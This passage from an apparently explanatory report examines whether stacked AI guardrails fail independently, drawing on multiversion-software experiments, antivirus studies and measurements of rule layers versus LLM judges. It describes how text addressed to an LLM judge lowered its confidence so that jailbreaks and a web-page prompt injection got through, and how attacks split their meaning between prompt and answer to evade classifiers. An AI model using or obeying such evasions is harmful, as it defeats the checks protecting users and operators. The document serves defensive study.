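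Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority-vote system needs when some inputs are harder than others. They assumed that a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and that no input makes more than a tenth of the possible programs fail. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion then takes seventeen programs, whereas assuming independent failures gives five. They made up the distribution of difficulty behind these figures because nobody had measured one. Unlike adding layers to a veto stack, adding voters makes failure more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail.

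### Choosing layers that differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. An attack then has one difficulty for method A, θ_A, and another for method B, θ_B. For a pair with one layer of each kind, the joint miss rate is

E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

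A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the attacks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would. For the layers with separate hard fifths, the covariance is −0.0081, which lowers the joint failure rate from 1.96% to 1.15%.

Even when the covariance is positive, a pair that mixes methods A and B never misses more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. So if the all-A and all-B pairs miss equally often, the mixed pair misses no more often than either.

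This advice can be wrong if one method is much weaker. If we pair layer A from the example with a layer that misses 40% of attacks whatever their difficulty, the two fail independently and their joint miss rate is 0.14 × 0.40 = 5.6%. A second layer just like A, which finds the same fifth of attacks hard, would have given a lower rate of 5.2%. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about choosing software methods, and add that two mediocre methods that differ enough can sometimes beat a pair of the best ones.

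There is little evidence of pairs that fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived because researchers had planted errors in that experiment. They doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. They are also wary of backups that measure different things, such as two aircraft instruments based on different physical principles. The different principles make both sensors less likely to break, but the software that processes their readings may still contain related mistakes.

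Developers can also make layers less different after building them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Two guardrails could become more alike in a similar way if their developers keep patching them against the same attacks.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

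In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Supporters of the method expected that separately written programs would rarely fail together. Because it was expensive, it was used mostly in safety-critical work, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to try it again.

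*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

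The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 joint failures. With a million tests, even a trivial departure from independence might have been statistically significant, but the observed number was about ten times the expected one.

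About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, several students wrote code that checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle they formed. The angle can be 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line, and more than one student forgot one of these values. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. For this fault φ is 0.40, the highest value possible with such unequal failure rates.

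Some programs failed together even though their faults seemed unrelated. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* traces this to the calculations that particular inputs required, since two different errors can both affect the same unusual input. So finding different bugs in two guardrail layers is weak evidence that the layers will miss different inputs.

The *Reply* answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working on a class project, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

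Knight and Leveson had good answers to most of these criticisms. The rival experiment counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Its specification was longer largely because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which leaves less room for diversity. The critics' programmers were also students. A team led by Eckhardt at NASA also rejected independence after testing 20 programs from four universities, written by a process close to the one the critics favoured.

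The objection about students is harder to dismiss, because none of these experiments used professional programmers. Knight and Leveson guess that professionals' errors would be less random, and so might coincide more often. They mention that a participant with over ten years' experience and a student with none wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. That is one case, and nobody tested the guess. They also limit their conclusion to the problem they studied.

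They found that extra programs still helped on average. They calculated that groups of three, deciding by majority vote, would have had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the groups varied widely, and that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Combining antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are closer to guardrails than missile software is, because they look for hostile material and any one of them can block it. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) covers 32 engines and 1,599 pieces of malware collected by a network of decoy computers in 2008. The checking service VirusTotal ran each sample through the engines every day for at least a month. Only one sample was caught by every engine on every day. The hardest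 sample to catch got past 21 engines at least once, but none got past all 32.

*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used the same data to calculate what every possible combination of engines would have caught if one alarm were enough to block a file. It left out the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit.

| Engines combined | Possible combinations | Combinations that caught everything |
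|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 325 | 80 (25%) |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 (52%) |
| 4 | 14,950 | 10,985 (73%) |

The worst of these 26 engines failed on between 1% and 10% of the daily checks, while even the worst pairs failed on less than 1%. Combining two engines also shortened the time a computer was exposed to new malware, because the user was protected as soon as either engine's company wrote a detection rule.

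Failures can still be dependent when the gain is large, and there were signs that some samples were harder to detect than others. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), at least three quarters of the samples were almost never missed by the ten best engines, but the hardest were missed at least half the time. Eckhardt and Lee derived joint failures from this pattern of easy and hard cases.

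Several features of the data make the results a poor forecast for guardrails. The researchers had no harmless files, so they could not count false alarms, which add up when any engine can block a file. Many of the samples were probably near-copies, since the 1,054 that appeared only once fell into just 81 families. Nobody changed the malware in response to a particular combination of engines. VirusTotal also shares samples with the antivirus companies, so an engine could improve during the study because of what its rivals had caught.

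### When layers share a cause of failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event or defect makes several components fail. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Two LLM judges would be open to such a failure if both relied on the same online model and let everything through whenever it was unavailable.

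The usual measure is the beta factor (β), which Yang defines as the probability that a common cause of one component's failure makes the others fail too. In the simplest model, β is the share of each component's failures that are common to all. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks and β is 10%. Shared causes alone then let through 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of attacks, ten times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. Reducing the layers' separate failures can't bring the joint rate below 0.1%. When miss rates are equal and this low, and shared causes are the only source of dependence, φ nearly equals β.

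Differences in how hard attacks are to detect can produce the same φ in layers that share no parts. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that components that are more likely to fail in some conditions than in others will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even without a shared defect. A developer therefore can't tell from a high φ what to repair. If both judges depend on one online service, moving one to another service removes that cause. This doesn't help if both find the same attacks hard, in which case the developer needs a layer that finds those attacks easier.

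## Which differences in type make layers fail differently

Developers usually have to choose guardrail layers before anyone has counted the attacks that both would miss. They can check in advance how the layers differ in type, and four differences might matter:

- The layers may decide in different ways, as a fixed pattern and an LLM judge do.
- They may have learned from different data.
- They may come from different companies.
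- An attacker may be able to give instructions to one layer but not to the other. An LLM judge may obey an instruction in the text it is checking, whereas a rule that compares an email's recipient with a list cannot.

A rule layer and an LLM judge differ in all four ways. Two judges from different companies have different suppliers and perhaps somewhat different training data, but they decide in much the same way, and an attacker can address both.

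### A rule layer and four judges

Yang tested both kinds of pair on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a shell command or changing who can access a cloud account. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions a guardrail should block. The others are harmless or deserve only a warning. Layers could refer an action to a person instead of deciding. In the figures below, a referral counts as stopping the action unless noted otherwise.

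The rule layer, which comes from Yang's own agent-checking system, AgentTrust, compares the text of each action with 174 patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. An older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus. Each judge received the proposed action with its tool and parameters, rated five kinds of risk and gave a verdict. Yang hid the written description of each case from the judges because many of them revealed the answer.

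The rule layer was a much better second layer for Opus than Haiku was, even though it missed more harmful actions on its own. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%), and the rule layer missed 75 (13.4%). If failures were independent, Haiku and Opus would both miss about 6 actions, and the rule layer and Opus would both miss about 8. The actual overlap was 29 for Haiku and Opus, and 7 for the rule layer and Opus.

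### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses this difference as the number of independent layers that would let through as much as the real stack does. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, they all miss a share gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate and solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers, g is √(p₁p₂). Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers.

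Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so g is 0.1054. Their joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.0518, which gives

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188 and the joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125:

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06.

So the two judges were equivalent to about one and a third independent layers, while the rule layer and Opus were equivalent to two. The table gives the results for every pair. Each expected figure is the product of the two layers' separate miss rates, multiplied by 560.

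| Pair | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.80 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 6.2 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
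| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.4 | 1.57 |

Every pair that includes the rule layer scores higher than every pair of judges. The correlation between the two layers' misses (φ) ranges from −0.04 to 0.04 for the rule pairs and from 0.15 to 0.60 for the judge pairs. GPT-5.5 shares few misses with any partner because it missed only 8 actions, partly because it referred 47 to a person. When referrals count as misses, the judge pairs score 1.22 to 1.44 and the rule pairs score 1.86 to 2.09.

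The result also held when Yang repeated the test with fixed, mostly older versions of the three Anthropic models as judges. Individual miss rates changed a lot (Sonnet 5 had missed 95 actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21), but the rule pairs still scored 1.80 or more and the judge pairs 1.69 or less.

Like φ, the score is harder to read when miss rates are unequal. Maximum overlap gives the minimum score, which is 1 for two equally good layers. For the earlier pair that missed 5% and 20% of attacks, the minimum is ln(0.05) / ln(0.10) = 1.30, even though the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum for each pair and rescales the score so that 0 means maximum overlap and 1 means independence. On that scale, Haiku and Opus score 0.32, while the rule layer and Opus score 1.06.

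A stack with a high score can still be unsafe. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks score exactly 2, but together they let 81% through.

### Judges from different companies

In the table, pairs that include GPT-5.5 score slightly higher than pairs of Anthropic judges, so using judges from two companies may help a little. But about half of the gap disappears when referrals count as misses. Some of the rest may come from how Yang collected the GPT-5.5 verdicts, which are from an earlier collection with no record of the model version or settings.

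Yang then added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and recorded the model version on every call. On the 431 harmful actions it checked, its misses correlated with those of the other four judges at a φ of 0.27 to 0.44. Its pairings with those judges scored 1.31 to 1.43, close to the 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from one company. Its pairing with the rule layer had a φ of 0.06 and scored 1.84. Yang concludes that the pairs with reliable records show no advantage from using judges from different companies.

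Research on other tasks gives reasons to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often on these questions, and about seven points more often in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs.

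Those figures are only indirect evidence about guardrails. A guardrail usually has to either allow or block, so two guardrails that are both wrong about an attack have given the same wrong answer. A stack's protection depends on how often both are wrong, which the 60% figure does not measure.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and check their products against the same tests. It cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. In other work it cites, combining different models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as independence would predict. The choice of models mattered far more than the language or the prompts. A second company's model may therefore help,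 but a developer can't tell how much from the company's name.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine LLM judges on a text-labelling task and found an average φ of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. This count differs from Yang's measure because it describes judges who vote, rather than layers that can each block.

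Yang's data show a similar pattern for guardrails. The three Anthropic judges together missed 26 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 21 of them, but 8 of those 21 were referrals to a person. Adding the rule layer instead caught 22 of the 26. If referrals count as misses, the three judges missed 32 harmful actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 13 and the rule layer caught 28.

### Separating the method from the data

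The rule layer and the judges differ both in how they decide and in what their developers built them from, so Yang's comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An attacker's ability to instruct a judge probably doesn't explain the gap, since nobody wrote or revised the test cases in response to the judges' verdicts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) comes closer to testing the method alone. It compares a probe, which uses the main model's internal activations, with two classifiers trained on the same distribution of examples. Combining the probe with the larger classifier allowed the fewest successful attacks and did much better than either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers.

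That suggests a different method of deciding can help even when the training data are the same. But the experiment blended the two scores into one instead of giving each layer a veto, and the correlation covers all the scores, not just the misses. Two probes may overlap heavily. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, two probes that read the same network and were trained on the same examples had the highest φ of any pair, 0.65, though this was only 0.026 above their baseline for chance.

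Different training data should help most when one layer was trained on material that the other wasn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in another script. If neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can interpret it, both will miss the same request, however rarely they both miss one in English. The book reports no measurements to support this, but the argument fits the earlier examples of classifiers that failed on Zulu or on text typed with the wrong keyboard setting. A developer with Telugu-speaking users would gain more from a second classifier trained on such text than from one that differs only in who made it.

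Yang also tested whether disguised commands explained the judges' shared misses. Of the 560 harmful actions, 65 used an encoded or indirect form. These got past two judges at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty. But very few of them got past any two judges, so the test can't rule out a shared weakness to some disguises. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

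### Why a layer must also be competent

An upgrade to the rule layer shows why a developer should not choose layers by their individual miss rates. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals as misses). But when Yang compared the old and new rule layers as additions to each possible group of three judges, the new rules caught nothing that the group had missed. On the test cases about cloud services, where the pack had nearly all its effect, all four judges had already caught every action it newly blocked.

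The upgrade even lowered the rule layer's scores with the judges on those cases. With Haiku, for example, the score fell from 2.03 to 1.81, although the stack let through exactly the same actions as before. The pack had removed only misses that the rule layer did not share with Haiku, so shared misses made up a larger part of what was left. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that the upgrade had made the stack worse, by relying on the score alone, or better, by relying on the rule layer's own miss rate.

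A weak rule layer can work differently from the judges and still add little because it misses too much. Yang tried a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions. It caught a few that groups of three judges had missed, which was more than the upgrade added, but the main rule layer added about ten times as many.

How well a layer works also depends on the kind of action it checks. Yang's cases came from three collections, and the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of them. The default rules did not target the area covered by the third, which included cloud accounts, software deployment and related work, and there the layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

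These miss rates greatly affect how much an independent layer helps. An independent layer that misses 6% of attacks would remove 94% of a judge's misses, but one that misses 52.9% would remove only 47%. In one of the familiar collections, stacks with the rule layer did significantly better than pairs of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons, with referrals counted as misses. In the unfamiliar collection, the results favoured stacks with the rule layer in one of 12 comparisons.

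So a useful layer must be good at catching the attacks the application will face and also different from the other layers. A developer could check the first by testing the layer on harmful actions from the application's own area, and the second by counting how many of the existing layers' misses it catches.

A second layer also adds false alarms. Yang's rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these were the same, so together they flagged 28, or 11%. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary use because some of the harmless cases were deliberately difficult. Layers whose misses are nearly unrelated can still share false alarms. For this pair, φ was 0.06 for misses and 0.31 for false alarms.

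### How far Yang's result extends

Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but did not establish that the misses are independent. Yang tested for independence using the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed with the odds that it misses one the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. Before running the test, Yang set a range of 0.5 to 2 as close enough to 1.

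None of the four rule pairs passed. Three of them had too few joint misses to pass even if the true ratio had been exactly 1. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 had only two joint misses, a result compatible with any ratio from 0.3 to 10. Yang also tried a looser standard, under which a pair passed if φ was reliably below 0.3. All the rule pairs passed, but so did the judge pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses are clearly correlated. Yang had included the judge pairs to check the standard, and so rejected it.

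The difference between rule pairs and judge pairs is also clear only when the three collections are combined. Rule pairs scored higher in each collection, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules whenever a case in another exposed a gap. This probably makes the rule layer look more competent than it would be on new cases, but the added rules had little effect on the measured overlap. On the collection that prompted them, the pairs scored 1.67 to 1.74 before the additions and 1.66 to 1.82 afterwards.

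Results were weaker on another research team's collection of risky shell scripts, where all the layers did badly. Of 558 scripts, the rule layer missed 431 and the three Anthropic judges missed between 336 and 407, with referrals counted as misses. On the scale where 0 means maximum overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, about half of their 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the rule layer was still the more independent partner. Even if the rule layer and the best judge had failed independently, 47% of the scripts would have gotten past both.

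Yang tested only one rule-based method, matching patterns in text, and included no trained classifier or human reviewer. A permission system that ignores wording might overlap with the judges even less, but Yang did not test one.

Finally, nobody adapted an attack to the layers. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. An attacker can also write text intended to influence the judge.

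### Judges that follow the text they check

In October 2025 OpenAI released Guardrails, a set of checks that developers can add to an application. Some use fixed methods, such as a filter for web addresses. Others are LLM judges, including one that looks for jailbreaks and one that looks for prompt injections in tool calls and their results. By default, both judges used GPT-4.1 mini and blocked anything it classified as an attack with at least 70% confidence.

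Four days later, McCauley and Schulz (2025), who work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, described in *Same Model, Different Hat* how they had got past both judges. One judge blocked their jailbreak with 95% confidence. When they added text addressed to the judge, its confidence fell to 67.5%, just below the threshold, so the prompt went through and the protected model gave the harmful answer. The same approach worked on the other judge with text on a web page. The agent read the page and tried to send a secret value to an outside address.

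In both cases, a single text misled the model and the layer meant to protect it. The model and the layer had different jobs, but both were language models reading material from the attacker. Another company's model would have the same weakness as a judge. McCauley and Schulz did not test whether the same text would mislead another judge, but Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) notes that HiddenLayer had earlier found one jailbreak technique that worked on all the major models.

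McCauley and Schulz call the use of LLM judges against prompt injection "fundamentally flawed", which goes further than their evidence. Each judge caught the original attack with high confidence, so the attackers had to do extra work to fool it. McCauley and Schulz showed that an attack was possible but gave no success rate over many attempts. They also did not report testing the judges alongside the framework's other checks. Their main recommendation, independent layers of validation, is in HiddenLayer's commercial interest, although Yang's results support it.

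*Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) reports that text imitating a classification policy could steer Jev, a newer model used as a judge, and get past a check on risky tool calls in LangChain, a framework for building agents. Frichette and Al-Kassar work for Datadog, which sells security products.

OpenAI had already described the weakness in its 2023 guide *How to use guardrails*, which told developers that LLM guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself". Malwarebytes quoted this warning in its report on HiddenLayer's finding but included no response from OpenAI.

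OpenAI has since changed the jailbreak judge. According to its documentation page *Jailbreak Detection*, the judge now reads earlier turns of the conversation and by default no longer writes out its reasoning. OpenAI made the second change to save time and money, and does not present it as a defence. The check is still an LLM judge, with the same default model and threshold that HiddenLayer tested. In the JavaScript version's documentation, OpenAI advises developers to add a separate moderation check as a second layer, because the judge looks for manipulation and does not flag a harmful request made plainly.

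In OpenAI's own tests, the default judge model caught none of the jailbreaks at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, whereas the larger GPT-4.1 caught all of them. The default model did far better at checking tool calls, with a catch rate of 98.6% at the same false-alarm rate, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*. However, OpenAI created those test cases itself, using problems such as unrelated tool calls and leaked data. The tests do not measure how the judge handles text written to mislead it, and HiddenLayer used such text to get past the judge.

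By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on controls that do not depend on recognising an attack. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI concedes that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world usually fail to catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will deceive. The employer can limit the damage by using ordinary software to cap the refunds the worker can give. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it asks the user to approve the transfer or blocks it.

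Controls of this kind still leave gaps. The office assistant's list of approved suppliers, for example, would let it send the whole contracts folder to any supplier on the list. An LLM judge might detect that the employee had asked only for a payment date, so it could be a useful second layer, even though an attacker may sometimes mislead it.

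## What input, tool and output controls can each see

The prompt shows that the employee never asked to send the contracts folder to the printing firm, but the approved-supplier rule doesn't use the prompt, so a better list of suppliers would not stop the folder from being sent. Where the developer puts a check largely determines what information it receives, and therefore what it can catch.

### The evidence at each position

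An input check receives the wording of a prompt. If it also runs on retrieved material, it receives any text hidden in an email while the software still knows who sent the message. After the model has read the email, only the effects of the hidden text remain, and they can be very hard to notice. Suppose hidden text in the printing firm's invoice tells the assistant to describe a price increase as already agreed. The assistant writes one ordinary sentence about the price and sends nothing, so a tool gate has no call to inspect, and the sentence contains nothing that would trigger an output filter that receives only the answer.

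Some attacks don't change the answer. OverThink, one of six benchmarks used in *MAS-Guard*, plants decoy problems in retrieved material to make a model spend far longer than necessary on a simple question, at the operator's expense. An attack succeeds if the model uses at least twice as many reasoning tokens as it does without the decoy, and at least 256 more. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent and no guardrails, 34.5% of these attacks succeeded. Checks inside the agent, which covered retrieved text, cut the success rate to zero. With checks on the messages entering and leaving the agent instead, it was 34.6%.

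A tool gate receives the exact values that ordinary software is about to use. Say an employee asks the assistant to send the signed contract to Maria at the printing firm, and the assistant picks another Maria from the address book, who works for a competitor. There is no attacker, and both the prompt and the answer, "I've sent the contract to Maria," are harmless. The mistake is in the recipient field, and only a check of that field before the mail tool runs can prevent it.

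An output filter checks text that did not exist when the earlier controls ran. An employee might ask what the contracts folder says about delivery dates and get a summary that includes a driver's home address and bank details from an appendix. The request was innocent, and the assistant had permission to open the folder. A check on the folder could also find the bank details, but it could not predict whether the model would copy them into the answer. Blocking every contract that contains bank details would prevent the assistant from answering legitimate questions about those contracts.

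*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a small test of the same text classifiers on files used in attacks and on outgoing data. Protect AI's v2 detector, one of those Hackett and colleagues tested, flagged none of the 19 sets of attack files but flagged three of the five samples of outgoing data: a settings file, an access key and some customer records. A scanner built on Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 19 and one of the five. Both caught three plain jailbreaks included as controls. The samples are too small to estimate a detection rate, and in the Protect AI test the software cut off each set of files after 512 tokens, so the hostile instructions may never have reached the detector.

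Later checks can have more evidence than earlier ones. An input classifier has to decide before there is an answer. A tool gate can receive the employee's request along with the proposed call, and an output filter can receive the prompt along with the answer. But by the time a later check runs, a tool may have acted or the model may have wasted computing time. When an answer appears word by word, the output filter also has to judge it before it is complete, because it can't take back what the user has already read.

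### Meaning split between the prompt and the answer

In January 2025 Anthropic described a system with one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer, designed mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

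Sharma and colleagues did not expect either classifier to be perfect, and compared the two to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. They also expected that attackers might ask the model to answer in code, so they trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a code.

In their tests, the stack refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. Invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a subject. One apparent success was due to a software error that kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier had flagged it. Anthropic's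 *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme did produce one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses found in further testing. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model put them together, so the input classifier did not recognise the request. An attacker could also have the model answer in substitute terms that only make sense to someone who has read the prompt. For example, if the prompt uses "the audit" for a surprise party and "the file" for the cake, the answer "collect the file at four, before the audit" looks like office business to anyone without the prompt. Attackers could combine the two methods, leaving the input and output classifiers each with only part of the meaning.

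These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. Many of the answers an attacker obtained this way would therefore be unreliable. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The researchers used the existing input classifier without special training and let it read the answer too.

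They then paid testers to attack both systems with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

The exchange classifier's rate is about half the pair's, but the counts are small. If the systems had been equally weak and each discovery independent of the others, testers would still have made two or fewer discoveries against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is an improvement. Four attacks on the pair got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while one attack on the exchange classifier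 did so, after 100 hours.

The systems also protected different models. The pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this matters little, because earlier work had found that resistance depended mainly on the classifiers. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the old output classifier was a smaller language model than its replacement, so the new system had both more context and more capacity to interpret it. False refusals don't explain the gap, because the researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, and the exchange classifier refused less real traffic.

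One layer with more context seems to have beaten two layers with less, which challenges the idea that developers should add layers. The objection is right for attacks that split their meaning between the prompt and the answer. Splitting makes an attack hard for both classifiers to detect, which is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. A third classifier that read only prompts or only answers would have had the same problem.

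The result is much weaker evidence against layers of different types, because Anthropic replaced two text classifiers trained in similar ways, and neither was a rule or a permission. The exchange classifier also still checks both before and during the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that developers could add an output-only classifier behind it, but Anthropic did not test that combination.

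One reason to try a classifier that reads only the output is that it's harder for an attacker to address directly. A classifier that reads the prompt also reads anything the attacker wrote to mislead it, as OpenAI's judges did in McCauley and Schulz's attack. An output-only classifier receives the attacker's words only if the model repeats them, though having less context also makes it easier to fool with a code.

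### Adding evidence from inside the model

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Anthropic reduced this with two cascades, in which a first check that uses little compute determines what goes to a second check that uses more. The table compares all four systems, with compute shown relative to the original pair.

| System | Model protected | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
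|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%.

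A probe uses the main model's internal activations, which none of the other controls can see. By the time the model answers a disguised request, these activations may reflect the request's real meaning even if the text still looks harmless. That could explain why the probe and the external classifier complemented each other in the tests described earlier. The researchers chose the best weighting of the two scores on the same 7,000 or so exchanges they used to measure its performance, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did.

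As in any cascade, an attack that passes the first check never reaches the second. But Anthropic can set a low threshold for escalation, because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time and does not lead to a refusal.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, as a trial alongside normal service. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the first generation in 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for their own comparison, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

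Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. After 30 hours' work, they found one serious vulnerability, which produced detailed answers to most of the eight questions. No attack got answers to all eight with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four, but a system as weak as the exchange classifier would have produced fewer than two in the same number of attempts. The questions and rewards had also partly changed by then. The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness.

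Bounty testers may also miss attacks that experts find. None of them found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers past the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

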